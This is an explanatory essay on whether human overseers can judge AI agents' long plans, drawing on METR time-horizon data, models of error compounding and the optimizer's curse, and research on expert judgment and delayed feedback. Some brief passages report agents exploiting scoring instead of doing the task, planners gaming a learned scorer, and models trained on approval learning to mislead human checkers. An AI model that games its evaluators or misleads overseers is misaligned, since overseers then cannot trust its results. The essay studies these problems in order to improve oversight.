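# Can human overseers judge plans that run longer than any they have made themselves?

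## What it means to judge a plan longer than one's own experience

An overseer approves, scores or audits a plan or a piece of work that another party, often an AI agent, produced. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools. When the plan is long, the overseer has to judge a course of action that will take weeks or months to play out. Managers, investors and grant committees have always judged other people's plans, and organisations usually give the long ones to people who have run long projects before. AI agents make that harder to arrange because they can produce more plans, and longer ones, than experienced people can read. So it matters whether people can reliably judge plans that run longer than any they have made.

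Suppose an agent proposes a twelve-week plan to move a company's billing system to new software. In weeks one and two, the agent finds and lists the pricing rules in the old system. It builds the new system in weeks three to six, runs both systems side by side in weeks seven to nine to compare their invoices, moves customers across in batches in weeks ten and eleven, and shuts the old system down in week twelve. The plan succeeds if every customer due an invoice at the end of week twelve gets a correct one. The manager who must approve it has led a dozen projects, none longer than three weeks. The document is clear, the dates add up, and nothing in it looks wrong to the manager. The question is how strongly the manager's failure to find a problem suggests that the plan will succeed.

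The plan horizon is the time from starting a plan to the outcome that decides whether it worked, here twelve weeks. Planning experience means the lengths of the plans that a person has made or supervised and seen through to the outcome. A two-year plan does not count if the person drafted it and left in month three, because they learned what such plans look like but very little about how they end. The manager's planning experience stops at three weeks, a quarter of the plan horizon. The manager may still be able to judge the plan if a twelve-week project is much like four three-week projects in a row. But a twelve-week project may also go wrong in ways that no three-week project ever does.

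### Approving, checking and auditing

The manager can judge the plan more than once. The first time is at approval, when only the plan exists. This is a foresight judgment, meaning that the manager makes it before anyone knows the outcome.

A checkpoint is a point during the plan at which the manager inspects interim results and may change or stop the work. At the end of week nine, for instance, the two systems have been producing invoices side by side, and the manager can see that 2% of them disagree instead of having to predict it. Only three weeks remain, a length of time the manager knows well. But those three weeks depend on nine weeks of decisions that the manager may not have followed, so the manager has less time to forecast but may still be in an unfamiliar situation.

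An auditor makes a hindsight judgment, knowing the outcome and working from the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's steps, including its messages, actions and tool results. If customers in one tax region receive wrong invoices in week twelve, the auditor looks for the root-cause step, the earliest step that introduced the fatal error and that nobody repaired. The agent might have misread a rounding rule in week two. The difficulty is finding that step in an enormous record, and the auditor has to predict very little.

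Even work with a clear pass mark can need an audit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, scores and checks its results. METR runs a model six times on every task, for a total of about a thousand runs, and a program scores most of the work. METR then uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which the agent may have earned its score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Several human reviewers examine the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores.

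### Three things that "long" can mean

The length of a plan most obviously means the calendar time it takes, which matters because conditions can change while the plan runs. Staff leave, a supplier changes its prices, or a tax rate goes up. But a plan can take twelve weeks and contain almost nothing to judge, for example if it consists of installing a machine, leaving it running and seeing whether it fails.

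A plan can also be long in the number of steps that depend on earlier ones. A weekend's data migration may involve hundreds of such steps, and models of how errors grow along a plan usually concern this kind of length. In METR's example, solving a thousand separate one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could work on them in parallel. A genuinely long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

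Feedback delay is the time between making a judgment and learning whether it was right. Each judgment about a plan has its own delay. The manager waits twelve weeks to learn whether approving the plan was wise, but only three to learn whether it was right to continue after week nine. The delay can also outlast the plan. If the agent mishandled customers who pay once a year, some of those errors will surface only at renewal, long after the company has declared the project a success.

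The billing plan is long in all three ways, which is realistic but makes it a poor experiment. If the manager misjudges it, nobody can tell whether the cause was changes in the world, the many interdependent steps, or the manager's lack of feedback on plans of that length. Much of the available evidence has the same defect. A forecasting study may vary calendar time but not the number of steps, while a study of agent trajectories may do the reverse, and neither necessarily records what the judges had planned before.

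### Discrimination and calibration

"Good judgment" covers two abilities, and a person can have one without the other. Discrimination is the ability to tell better plans from worse ones, even if the scores are all too high or too low. Calibration is the ability to state probabilities that match how often the predicted events happen.

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, rate the same ten plans, of which five later succeed and five fail. Ana gives a 95% chance of success to each plan that succeeds and 80% to each that fails. Ana's discrimination is perfect, since every successful plan is rated above every failed one. But Ana's calibration is very poor, because none of the plans rated at 80% worked, and Ana expected 87.5% of the ten to succeed when only half did. Ben gives all ten plans 50%, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

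Whether Ana's or Ben's failing does more harm depends on the decision. If the agent offers three rival billing plans and the company must pick one, it should ask Ana. If the company instead considers one plan at a time and approves any with more than a 70% chance of success, relying on Ana's estimates would lead it to approve all ten, and five would fail. Ana's error is easy to correct if someone records the outcomes. After ten plans, the company would learn to treat an 80% from Ana as a prediction of failure. Ben's scores can't be corrected, because he gave all ten plans the same number and no rescaling can separate them.

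Checking a manager's judgments against outcomes takes longer when the plans are long. A manager who runs three-week projects back to back sees ten outcomes in thirty weeks, but with twelve-week projects the same ten take more than two years. A manager who ranks long plans sensibly but feels far too sure of them might therefore go uncorrected for a long time, and nobody would know whether the manager resembled Ana or somebody worse.

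### When judging is easier than planning

The manager may still be able to judge the plan, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. The same is partly true of plans. If the agent had scheduled the deletion of the old billing records for week eight, before any customer had moved, the manager could object at once without having a better plan or ever having run a twelve-week project.

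Something like this happened when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations for its researchers to use. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The staff could evidently tell weak designs from stronger ones. But designing evaluations is METR's job, so its staff were judging plans of a kind they know how to make. Their success gives little reason to think the manager could judge a plan longer than any they have made.

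Judging a plan is also easier than making one mainly when the plan should be rejected. One flaw is enough to reject it, but to approve it the manager has to be fairly confident that no serious flaw remains, and that takes a sense of what usually goes wrong. Suppose the agent has forgotten about refunds that are half-processed when a customer moves to the new system. The steps in the plan are all correct, but one is missing, and only someone who has watched a system change over is likely to notice the gap. Or suppose that a choice in week four, sensible in itself, makes it impossible to go back to the old system in week eleven. To see this, the manager must think through the whole sequence, which is most of the work of planning.

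Other failures can't be found by reading the plan. If the old system's documentation is wrong, neither the agent nor the manager can tell from the plan, and only a checkpoint will help. Carelessness can also be harder to spot in an agent's plan than in a person's. A hasty human planner tends to leave visible signs of haste, and managers learn to use them. An agent that writes fluently whether or not it has thought a matter through doesn't leave those signs.

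### How long a task AI can do, and what the figure means

The question is pressing because the length of work that agents can do is growing fast. The usual measure comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% task time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, takes the typical time of those who succeed, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

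P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months. Press accounts have given higher figures. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a figure of about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

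The number measures neither how long an agent runs nor how far ahead it plans, though people often misread it. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. They can also propose work that they cannot complete. Drafting the billing plan might take a skilled person two or three days, which is within reach of a model with a 27-hour horizon, while carrying out the plan could be well beyond it. METR's tasks involve a lot of working time and often many dependent steps, but feedback comes almost at once because METR mostly picks tasks that a program can score.

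Twelve weeks of one person's full-time work is 480 hours, a little over four doublings above 27 hours. If the trend held, models would pass the manager's own three-week limit in the summer of 2027 and reach twelve weeks in early 2028. But counting doublings is a rough method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of thirty, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the analysis and found that the horizons themselves are less certain than the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every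 variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

The figures are lower for everyday work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on that work. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that, at 80% reliability, extrapolations from METR's chart overstate the horizon on real tasks by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. METR itself gives several reasons to expect a gap, including that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its human times reflect capable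 newcomers rather than people who already know the project.

The sceptics' figures do not make the overseer's job any easier. If a model fails half the time on tasks of a given length, somebody still has to work out which half, and a manager who came to trust an agent on training-run checks would trust it far too much on the coding. Some of the failures are consistent, which gives a discerning judge something to detect. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. For now people do the judging, even in a laboratory that is automating its research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the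 priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

These figures depend on human judgments of long work, but none of them measures how well a human overseer makes such judgments. As Faisal notes, most of the human completion times in METR's new suite are estimates. So for much of its longest work, METR relies on people to estimate how long a job would take without having watched anyone do it. If their estimates get worse as the jobs get longer, the longer time horizons will have larger errors than the shorter ones.

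## How errors of judgment should grow with a plan's length

How fast a judge's errors should grow with a plan's length depends on where the errors come from. Small flaws can accumulate, and noise can hide the real differences between plans. Anyone who picks the best-looking plan tends to pick an overrated one. Long plans also finish so rarely that judges get few chances to learn from them. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to model each of these simply and show which assumptions matter and what changes when they fail.

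### Small flaws pile up

Suppose the twelve-week billing plan has 48 steps, four a week. Each step has a 0.99 chance of being sound, independently of the others, and the plan is sound only if every step is. The chance that the whole plan is sound is then 0.99 to the power of 48, or about 0.62. For 100 steps it is about 0.37. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the same formula as a baseline and note that the chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

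At four steps a week, the manager's three-week projects had twelve steps each, and 89% of such projects would be wholly sound. If the manager expects the new plan to go about as well as the projects they remember, they will expect too much of it, even when they know exactly how reliable a single step is.

Errors in checking a plan also compound with its length. Suppose the manager reads every step and notices half of the flaws. If they find nothing wrong, the chance that the plan is sound is 94% for twelve steps, 79% for 48 and 60% for 100. So finding nothing wrong gives less assurance about a longer plan, even if the manager reads the hundredth step as carefully as the first. False objections accumulate as well. A manager who wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps will object to at least one step in 38% of flawless 48-step plans.

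Knowing the rule helps only if the manager has an accurate success rate for single steps. If the true rate is 98% instead of 99%, a twelve-step plan's chance of success drops from 89% to 78%, but a 100-step plan's chance drops from 37% to 13%.

### The half-life of an AI agent

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied similar arithmetic to the agents METR had tested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). He found that the results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The agent can manage tasks about a third as long as that horizon 80% of the time, and about a seventieth as long 99% of the time. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, that means nearly nine hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%. Ord suggested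 that the pattern arises because a long task is a chain of subtasks, all of them necessary, and agents recover badly from mistakes.

The data turned out to fall away from this curve. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the later version of METR's time-horizon paper, put the 80% horizons four to six times below the 50% ones, where a constant risk predicts about three. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate and accepted a reanalysis that lets the risk change. It uses a Weibull curve:

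P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

where t is the length of the task and T the agent's 50% horizon. With k = 1 the risk is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

This greatly changes the predictions at the extremes. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a plan with 480 hours of work about four times in a million under constant risk and about 2% of the time with k = 0.6. With k = 0.6, the 99% horizon also shrinks from 23 minutes to about a minute and a half. Ord adds that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer. Very little can be concluded from the data about very long tasks or very high reliability, and an overseer of long plans needs to know about both.

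The risk of failure can also fall across many tasks taken together without falling within any one of them. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure every hour and the other half a 50% risk. In the first hour, 30% of attempts fail. In the fourth hour, only 16% of the remaining attempts fail, because most of them are on the easier tasks, although no task has become safer. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a success-by-length curve with k below 1 can't rule it out. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the risk declines within a task, but this doesn't rule out a decline.

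Zhao then tested an assumption behind all of these readings, that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work done alone. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. A second model had a larger drop, of 31.5 percentage points, on its first 48 steps when the chain ran to 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. Real projects may behave differently from this toy task, but if the result carries over, a manager who has watched an agent do three weeks' work well should expect it to do the same work somewhat worse at the start of a twelve-week plan.

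Messier work shows similar signs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, reports that one model, GLM-4.5 Air, stopped before finishing even the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. If steps get worse as the task gets longer, success falls faster than the constant-risk curve predicts. Researchers have not settled on a single curve, and *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

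### Noise hides which plan is better

Compounding treats a plan as either sound or unsound, but the judge often has to say which of two workable plans is better. Suppose the true quality of plans has variance 1, and the judge's score for a plan is its true quality plus an error. Suppose also that the variance of the error grows in proportion to the plan's horizon, h, measured in units that make the two equal. Growth would be proportional if each month brought a new surprise unrelated to the earlier ones, because the variances of unrelated surprises add. The error for a nine-month plan would then have nine times the variance of the error for a one-month plan, and three times the standard deviation.

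The chance that the judge prefers the better plan is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(1/√(1+h))/π

which gives 75% for h = 1, 65% for h = 4 and 60% for h = 9.

The formula comes from comparing the true difference in quality between the plans with the difference between their scores. The true difference has variance 2. The score difference combines the true difference with the errors in the two scores, so it has variance 2(1+h), and the correlation between the two differences is 1/√(1+h). The judge chooses correctly whenever they have the same sign. After rescaling, we can picture the two differences as the positions of a single random point on a sheet of paper, measured along two lines through the centre, with the correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between the lines. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, and the two measurements have opposite signs only if it falls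 in one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle between the lines. The chance of a wrong choice is therefore that angle divided by 180 degrees. At h = 1 the angle is 45 degrees and the judge is wrong a quarter of the time. At h = 9 it is about 72 degrees and the judge is wrong 40% of the time.

Discrimination falls quickly at first and then slowly. Even at h = 100, the judge would be right 53% of the time, which helps over many decisions but hardly at all in a single one. Forecasters' measured accuracy also falls as they predict further ahead, but it may not follow this curve.

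### Picking the best of ten

The same noise causes larger errors when the judge chooses among many plans. The highest of ten normally distributed scores lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. At h = 1 the scores have variance 2, so the winner's score is on average 2.18 above the mean, measured in standard deviations of true quality. Half of the scores' variance is error, so half of that 2.18, about 1.09, is error too. At h = 9 the winner's score is 4.87 above the mean, and nine-tenths of that, about 4.4, is error. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula. On average, the winner's score overstates its true quality by √(V(1−λ)) times the expected maximum of the draws (here 1.54), where V is the variance of the error and λ, here 1/(1+h), is the share of the scores' variance that reflects true quality.

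| Plan horizon (h) | Chance of picking the better of two | Best of ten: overstatement | Best of ten: real advantage over an average plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 65% | 2.75 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 60% | 4.38 | 0.49 |

This is the optimizer's curse, and Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that it occurs even without bias. If the judge's errors average zero across the ten plans, the chosen plan will still disappoint on average, because a plan that the judge happens to overrate is more likely to come first. The curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put the expected disappointment among three options at 0.85 when they are equally good and 0.54 when there is a gap of 1 between their true values. The original paper had given the second figure as 0.22.

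Their remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average, and to pull noisier estimates further. In the model above, the judge should keep half of a plan's lead over the average at h = 1 and a tenth of it at h = 9. This corrects the judge's expectations, but it can change the choice only if the plans differ in length. For example, a short plan (h = 1) that scores 1 above average should be estimated at 0.5 above average, while a long one (h = 9) that scores 3 above should be estimated at only 0.3. A committee that compares the raw scores would choose the long plan, which is worse on average.

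### A proposer who wants approval

The plans considered so far were not written to win the judge's approval. A proposer who wants approval can draft a thousand plans and submit the one that looks best. At h = 9, that plan's real advantage over an average plan is about 1.02, twice that of the best of ten. But its score overstates its quality by 9.2, so the company gets a somewhat better plan that falls much further short of what the score led it to expect.

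Searching through more plans can also produce a worse one, if a few possible plans look excellent for bad reasons. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6, and the judge ranks them correctly, scoring them 0.62 and 0.48. The third turns up only 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4, but it scores 0.64. A random output has an average quality of 0.74. Picking the top-scoring output from ten draws raises the average to 0.81, because the third output is usually absent. With a hundred draws it is usually present, and the average drops to 0.47, even though the judge's scoring hasn't changed.

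Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found that this can do harm in simulated robots. They trained a scoring model on people's choices between pairs of clips, then had a planner search for actions that scored highly. For a drawer-opening task, one of the two labelled 300 pairs blind and agreed with the true ranking on about 98% of the pairs where they made a choice. A planner that searched hard against the resulting scorer opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the copied behaviour it started from opened it in all ten of its runs. Across their tasks, harder search cut true performance by up to 76%, even though the scorers still predicted 75% to 97% of the held-out test labels. A judge's accuracy on ordinary plans is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy on plans optimized against that judge. Adding judges helps only in part, since *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward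 Hacking* (2026) shows that averaging leaves their shared errors exploitable.

The evidence is weaker when people are the judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reported that training on human approval made language models better at convincing people of wrong answers when those people had only a few minutes to check. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the training set-up. They corrected one of the experiments, and its results did not support the original claim. I would expect the problem to be worse for long plans, since a larger share of their scores is error, but neither study varied plan length.

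### Few finished plans to learn from

In twenty years, a person who runs one project at a time and sees each through to the end can complete about 1,040 week-long projects, 240 month-long ones or 20 year-long ones. Suppose a manager splits the projects evenly between two methods, one that works 70% of the time and one that works 50% of the time. After twenty years, the chance that the worse method has done at least as well as the better one is under one in a thousand with month-long projects and about one in four with year-long projects.

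If a judge learns only from finished plans, doubling the horizon halves the number of outcomes to learn from and doubles the variance of the judge's estimates. This scarcity alone makes the error variance grow in proportion to the horizon, as the noise model assumed. Scarcity also makes the optimizer's curse harder to correct, because the judge needs a record of outcomes to know how much to lower the estimates.

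An overseer learns more by supervising several projects at once, but doesn't learn ten times as much from ten year-long projects as from one, because projects that run side by side share the same economy and often the same staff. By the formula that Arbuzov uses for judges with similar biases, ten outcomes with a correlation of 0.3 carry about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. Twenty years of supervising ten projects at a time would then give the equivalent of 54 independent outcomes instead of 200. The model understates how much the overseer learns in one respect. A year-long project also contains dozens of week-long pieces of work whose results arrive quickly, so only the lessons about how those pieces fit together are scarce.

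### Repairs and shared causes

In the compounding model, one bad step ruins a plan for good. Wang and colleagues relax this with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated or lost. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive. Survival still falls exponentially, but after the first steps only about half a percent of the surviving runs are lost at each step. For a judge, the number of flaws in a plan therefore matters less than whether somebody would notice them in time.

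Agents often don't notice errors. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. They studied only failed runs, so the figures can't show how often agents recover. Agents show signs of improvement. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating actions that had already failed, but only 2 of 32 failures by the later o1.

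Steps can also succeed or fail together. Suppose 98% of plans come from an agent that understands the job and makes no mistakes, and 2% come from one that has misunderstood it and gets half the steps wrong. The average step is still sound 99% of the time. But the chance that a whole plan is sound falls to 98% within a few steps and stays there however long the plan is. If errors were independent, it would fall to 37% at 100 steps. Spot checks also become far more useful. Checking ten random steps would almost certainly expose the confused agent, whereas with independent flaws it would give no information about the other ninety.

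Real agents seem to lie somewhere between these cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found a small positive correlation between errors in only one of four conditions, where the reasoning steps shared a context. In *Beyond pass@1*, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then levelled off at 52.1% on very long ones. Shared causes of error could explain the levelling off, but so could averaging across ten models of very different strength. Three of those models still succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks.

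### When the long run is easier to judge

The noise model held the true differences between plans fixed while the errors grew, but some differences grow too. Suppose one billing system saves a steady amount of staff time over another every month, and the judge's estimate for each month contains an independent error. Over h months, the advantage grows by a factor of h, while the standard deviation of the total error grows only by √h. The chance of picking the better system therefore rises from 75% over one month to 85% over four and 90% over nine. Similarly, a manager may be unable to predict which week will bring the most complaints and still judge the year's total quite well.

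This works only if the monthly errors are unrelated. Averaging twelve unrelated errors leaves 8% of the variance of a single month's error, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging leaves 91%. If the judge makes exactly the same mistake every month, the error grows as fast as the advantage, and the chance of picking the better system stays at 75% at every horizon. For example, a manager who misunderstands how customers pay will be wrong in the same direction all year.

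### Plans that will change

A plan doesn't have to be right to the end if people expect to revise it. If the manager returns every three weeks and can fix whatever has gone wrong, each approval covers only the next twelve steps. The probability that all twelve are sound is 0.89, whether the plan lasts twelve weeks or a year. The error in each judgment then depends on the time between reviews and doesn't grow with the plan's length.

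For that to hold, flaws have to show up by the next review and still be reversible. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. Frequent revision also can't make up for looking only a short way ahead. The planner in Bakshi and Bose's experiments revised its plan at every step, but it looked only 20 steps ahead. On a simulated one-legged robot, harder search lowered the true score from 575 to 396 even with a perfect scorer, because in most runs the robot fell too late for the look-ahead to include the fall.

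The week-four choice that rules out a return to the old billing system is the same kind of trap. To approve it, the manager has to judge what will happen seven weeks ahead, which is more than twice as long as any project they have run.

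## Experience, late feedback and the idea of a personal planning horizon

Some of what a manager learns from running a dozen three-week projects must apply to a twelve-week plan. How much depends on what the manager had a chance to learn. Psychologists have worked out fairly well when experience produces good judgment and when it produces only confidence. They have also watched capable people run simulated businesses and towns in which the effects of decisions are delayed. In management research, Elliott Jaques, a psychoanalyst who advised companies, went further. He argued that each person can work only so far into the future, and that managers need to be able to work further ahead than the people they supervise.

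### When experience can be trusted

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions are remarkably good. They expected to disagree when they began working together but mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable early signs of what will happen, and the expert must have learned those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

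Klein's fire commanders meet both conditions. They recognise the kind of fire, think of one course of action, imagine carrying it out and change it if they foresee a problem. They rarely compare options. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test does, from signs they struggle to describe. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because the price of a stock already reflects any public information that would predict it.

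The commander's mental run-through is very close to what the manager does when reading the billing plan. It works because the commander has seen, and heard about, many fires. In Kahneman and Klein's example, it fails in a skyscraper fire where the steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding. Even firefighters with decades of experience may have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves. Similarly, the manager may know a great deal about projects but little about what happens to one in its tenth week.

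Kahneman and Klein think such gaps are normal, and call the pattern fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at detecting fraud. Financiers, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with the short-term judgments can make them confident about the long-term ones. A dozen successful three-week projects could likewise make the manager confident about judging longer ones.

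A manager can feel confident about a plan without being able to judge it well. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. According to Kahneman and Klein, people tend to be confident when the information in front of them is consistent, whether or not it is any good. An agent can easily write a consistent plan, so the manager's feeling that the plan makes sense is weak evidence that the plan is good.

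Klein's research offers some reassurance, because good experts often notice when a case is unlike any they have met, and engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their field. A manager who could tell that the billing plan was outside their experience would pass it to somebody else, which might be as useful as judging it well. But people who lack expertise generally don't know it.

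### Learning from the wrong cases

The psychologist Robin Hogarth often told of a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms appeared. His predictions were always right because he was spreading the disease himself, by feeling each patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients. Hogarth called settings like this, where feedback is missing, poor or misleading, wicked learning environments. More experience in them can make a person's judgment worse. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and people can see which action led to which result.

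*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the distinction more exact by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases they later have to judge. The environment is kind if the two sets match apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a company that hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test never learns how the others would have done. If it also gives its new hires excellent mentors who help them succeed, the test will look better than it is.

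Hogarth and colleagues count predictions beyond the range of past data as one form of wickedness, and the manager is in this situation. Another hundred three-week projects would make the manager a better judge of three-week projects but would add no experience of longer ones. People usually fill such a gap by assuming that new cases will be like the old ones. Hogarth and colleagues add that it isn't clear, even in principle, how a person should correct for cases they have never seen.

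Long plans are also prone to the mentoring problem. Companies give extra money and their best staff to big projects that are slipping. The person who approved the project then sees it succeed, but never finds out how the plans they rejected would have done.

Both accounts favour short plans, for more than one reason. Suppose an overseer approves week-long plans, each moving one batch of customers to a new billing system. Each batch is much like the last, any wrong invoices appear within days, and usually only one or two decisions could have caused them. With month-long plans, the overseer still sees about a dozen outcomes a year under similar conditions, but each outcome has several possible causes. With a year-long plan, prices, staff and software may all have changed by the time the result arrives. The overseer then has to work out whether the plan was bad or merely unlucky, and whether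 the lesson still applies.

A plan's length doesn't settle how hard it is to judge, though. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among astronomers, who can predict an eclipse decades ahead, but little among stockbrokers, who can't predict the market a week ahead. A year-long plan to build a standard warehouse could easily be more predictable than a week-long plan to win back an angry customer. Inexperience with long plans is most likely to mislead an overseer when the plan depends on people and markets and nobody has carried out many like it.

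### When the effects of a decision come late

In an experiment by the management scientist John Sterman, 49 people each ran the part of a simulated economy that makes factories and machines. The players were students, scientists and executives, including several company presidents. They decided how much new capacity to order every two years over 72 simulated years. Each tried to keep capacity equal to demand, with equal penalties for having too much and too little. New capacity arrived only after a delay.

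In Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, players faced a task that looked easy. The economy began in balance, then customers' orders rose from 450 units to 500 in year four and stayed there. The players could see every figure on the screen, review the whole history and take as long as they liked. The ideal response restores the balance within five turns and scores 19, where lower is better. The players averaged 591, about 31 times the ideal score, and only four of them ever restored the balance.

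One typical player saw the shortage in year four and ordered 150 units, three times the usual amount. Because making machines takes machines, those orders added to demand, so the shortage got worse and the player ordered more. By about year 15 the new capacity had overtaken demand, and it kept arriving long after the player had cut orders sharply. Capacity peaked at more than three times its starting level, in response to a 10% rise in demand. The player then ordered nothing, let capacity fall too far and began a second cycle.

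Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, found the same mistake in his beer distribution game, in which teams of four ran a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player ordered beer from the next one up the chain and waited weeks for it to arrive. Customer demand rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and stayed there, but orders still swung wildly. The teams' costs averaged about ten times what they would have been under a good ordering rule. The study came out in a journal in 1989, and the game became a standard classroom exercise.

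In both experiments, a simple rule described the players' orders well:

orders = expected losses + a × (stock wanted − stock held) + b × (deliveries wanted − deliveries on the way)

The last term matters most. If b is zero, the player ignores everything already ordered. Suppose a manager needs ten engineers and hiring takes three months. The manager approves ten hires in January, sees ten empty desks in February and approves ten more, and does the same in March. In April the first ten arrive, with another twenty on the way. In the investment experiment, the rule accounted for 85% of the variation in orders, but Sterman could detect a response to pending deliveries in only 22 of the 49 players.

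Most of the beer game's players also thought that customer demand had caused the swings, when their own orders had. An overseer who made the same mistake about a failed project would blame the market and approve the next plan on the same assumptions.

These players were running a system rather than judging someone else's plan, but their mistakes suggest how a judge might go wrong. The ideal policy in the investment game requires the player to stop ordering when the shortage is at its worst. An overseer with the players' intuitions would probably object to that step in a good plan, and would see nothing wrong with the plan that leads to a glut.

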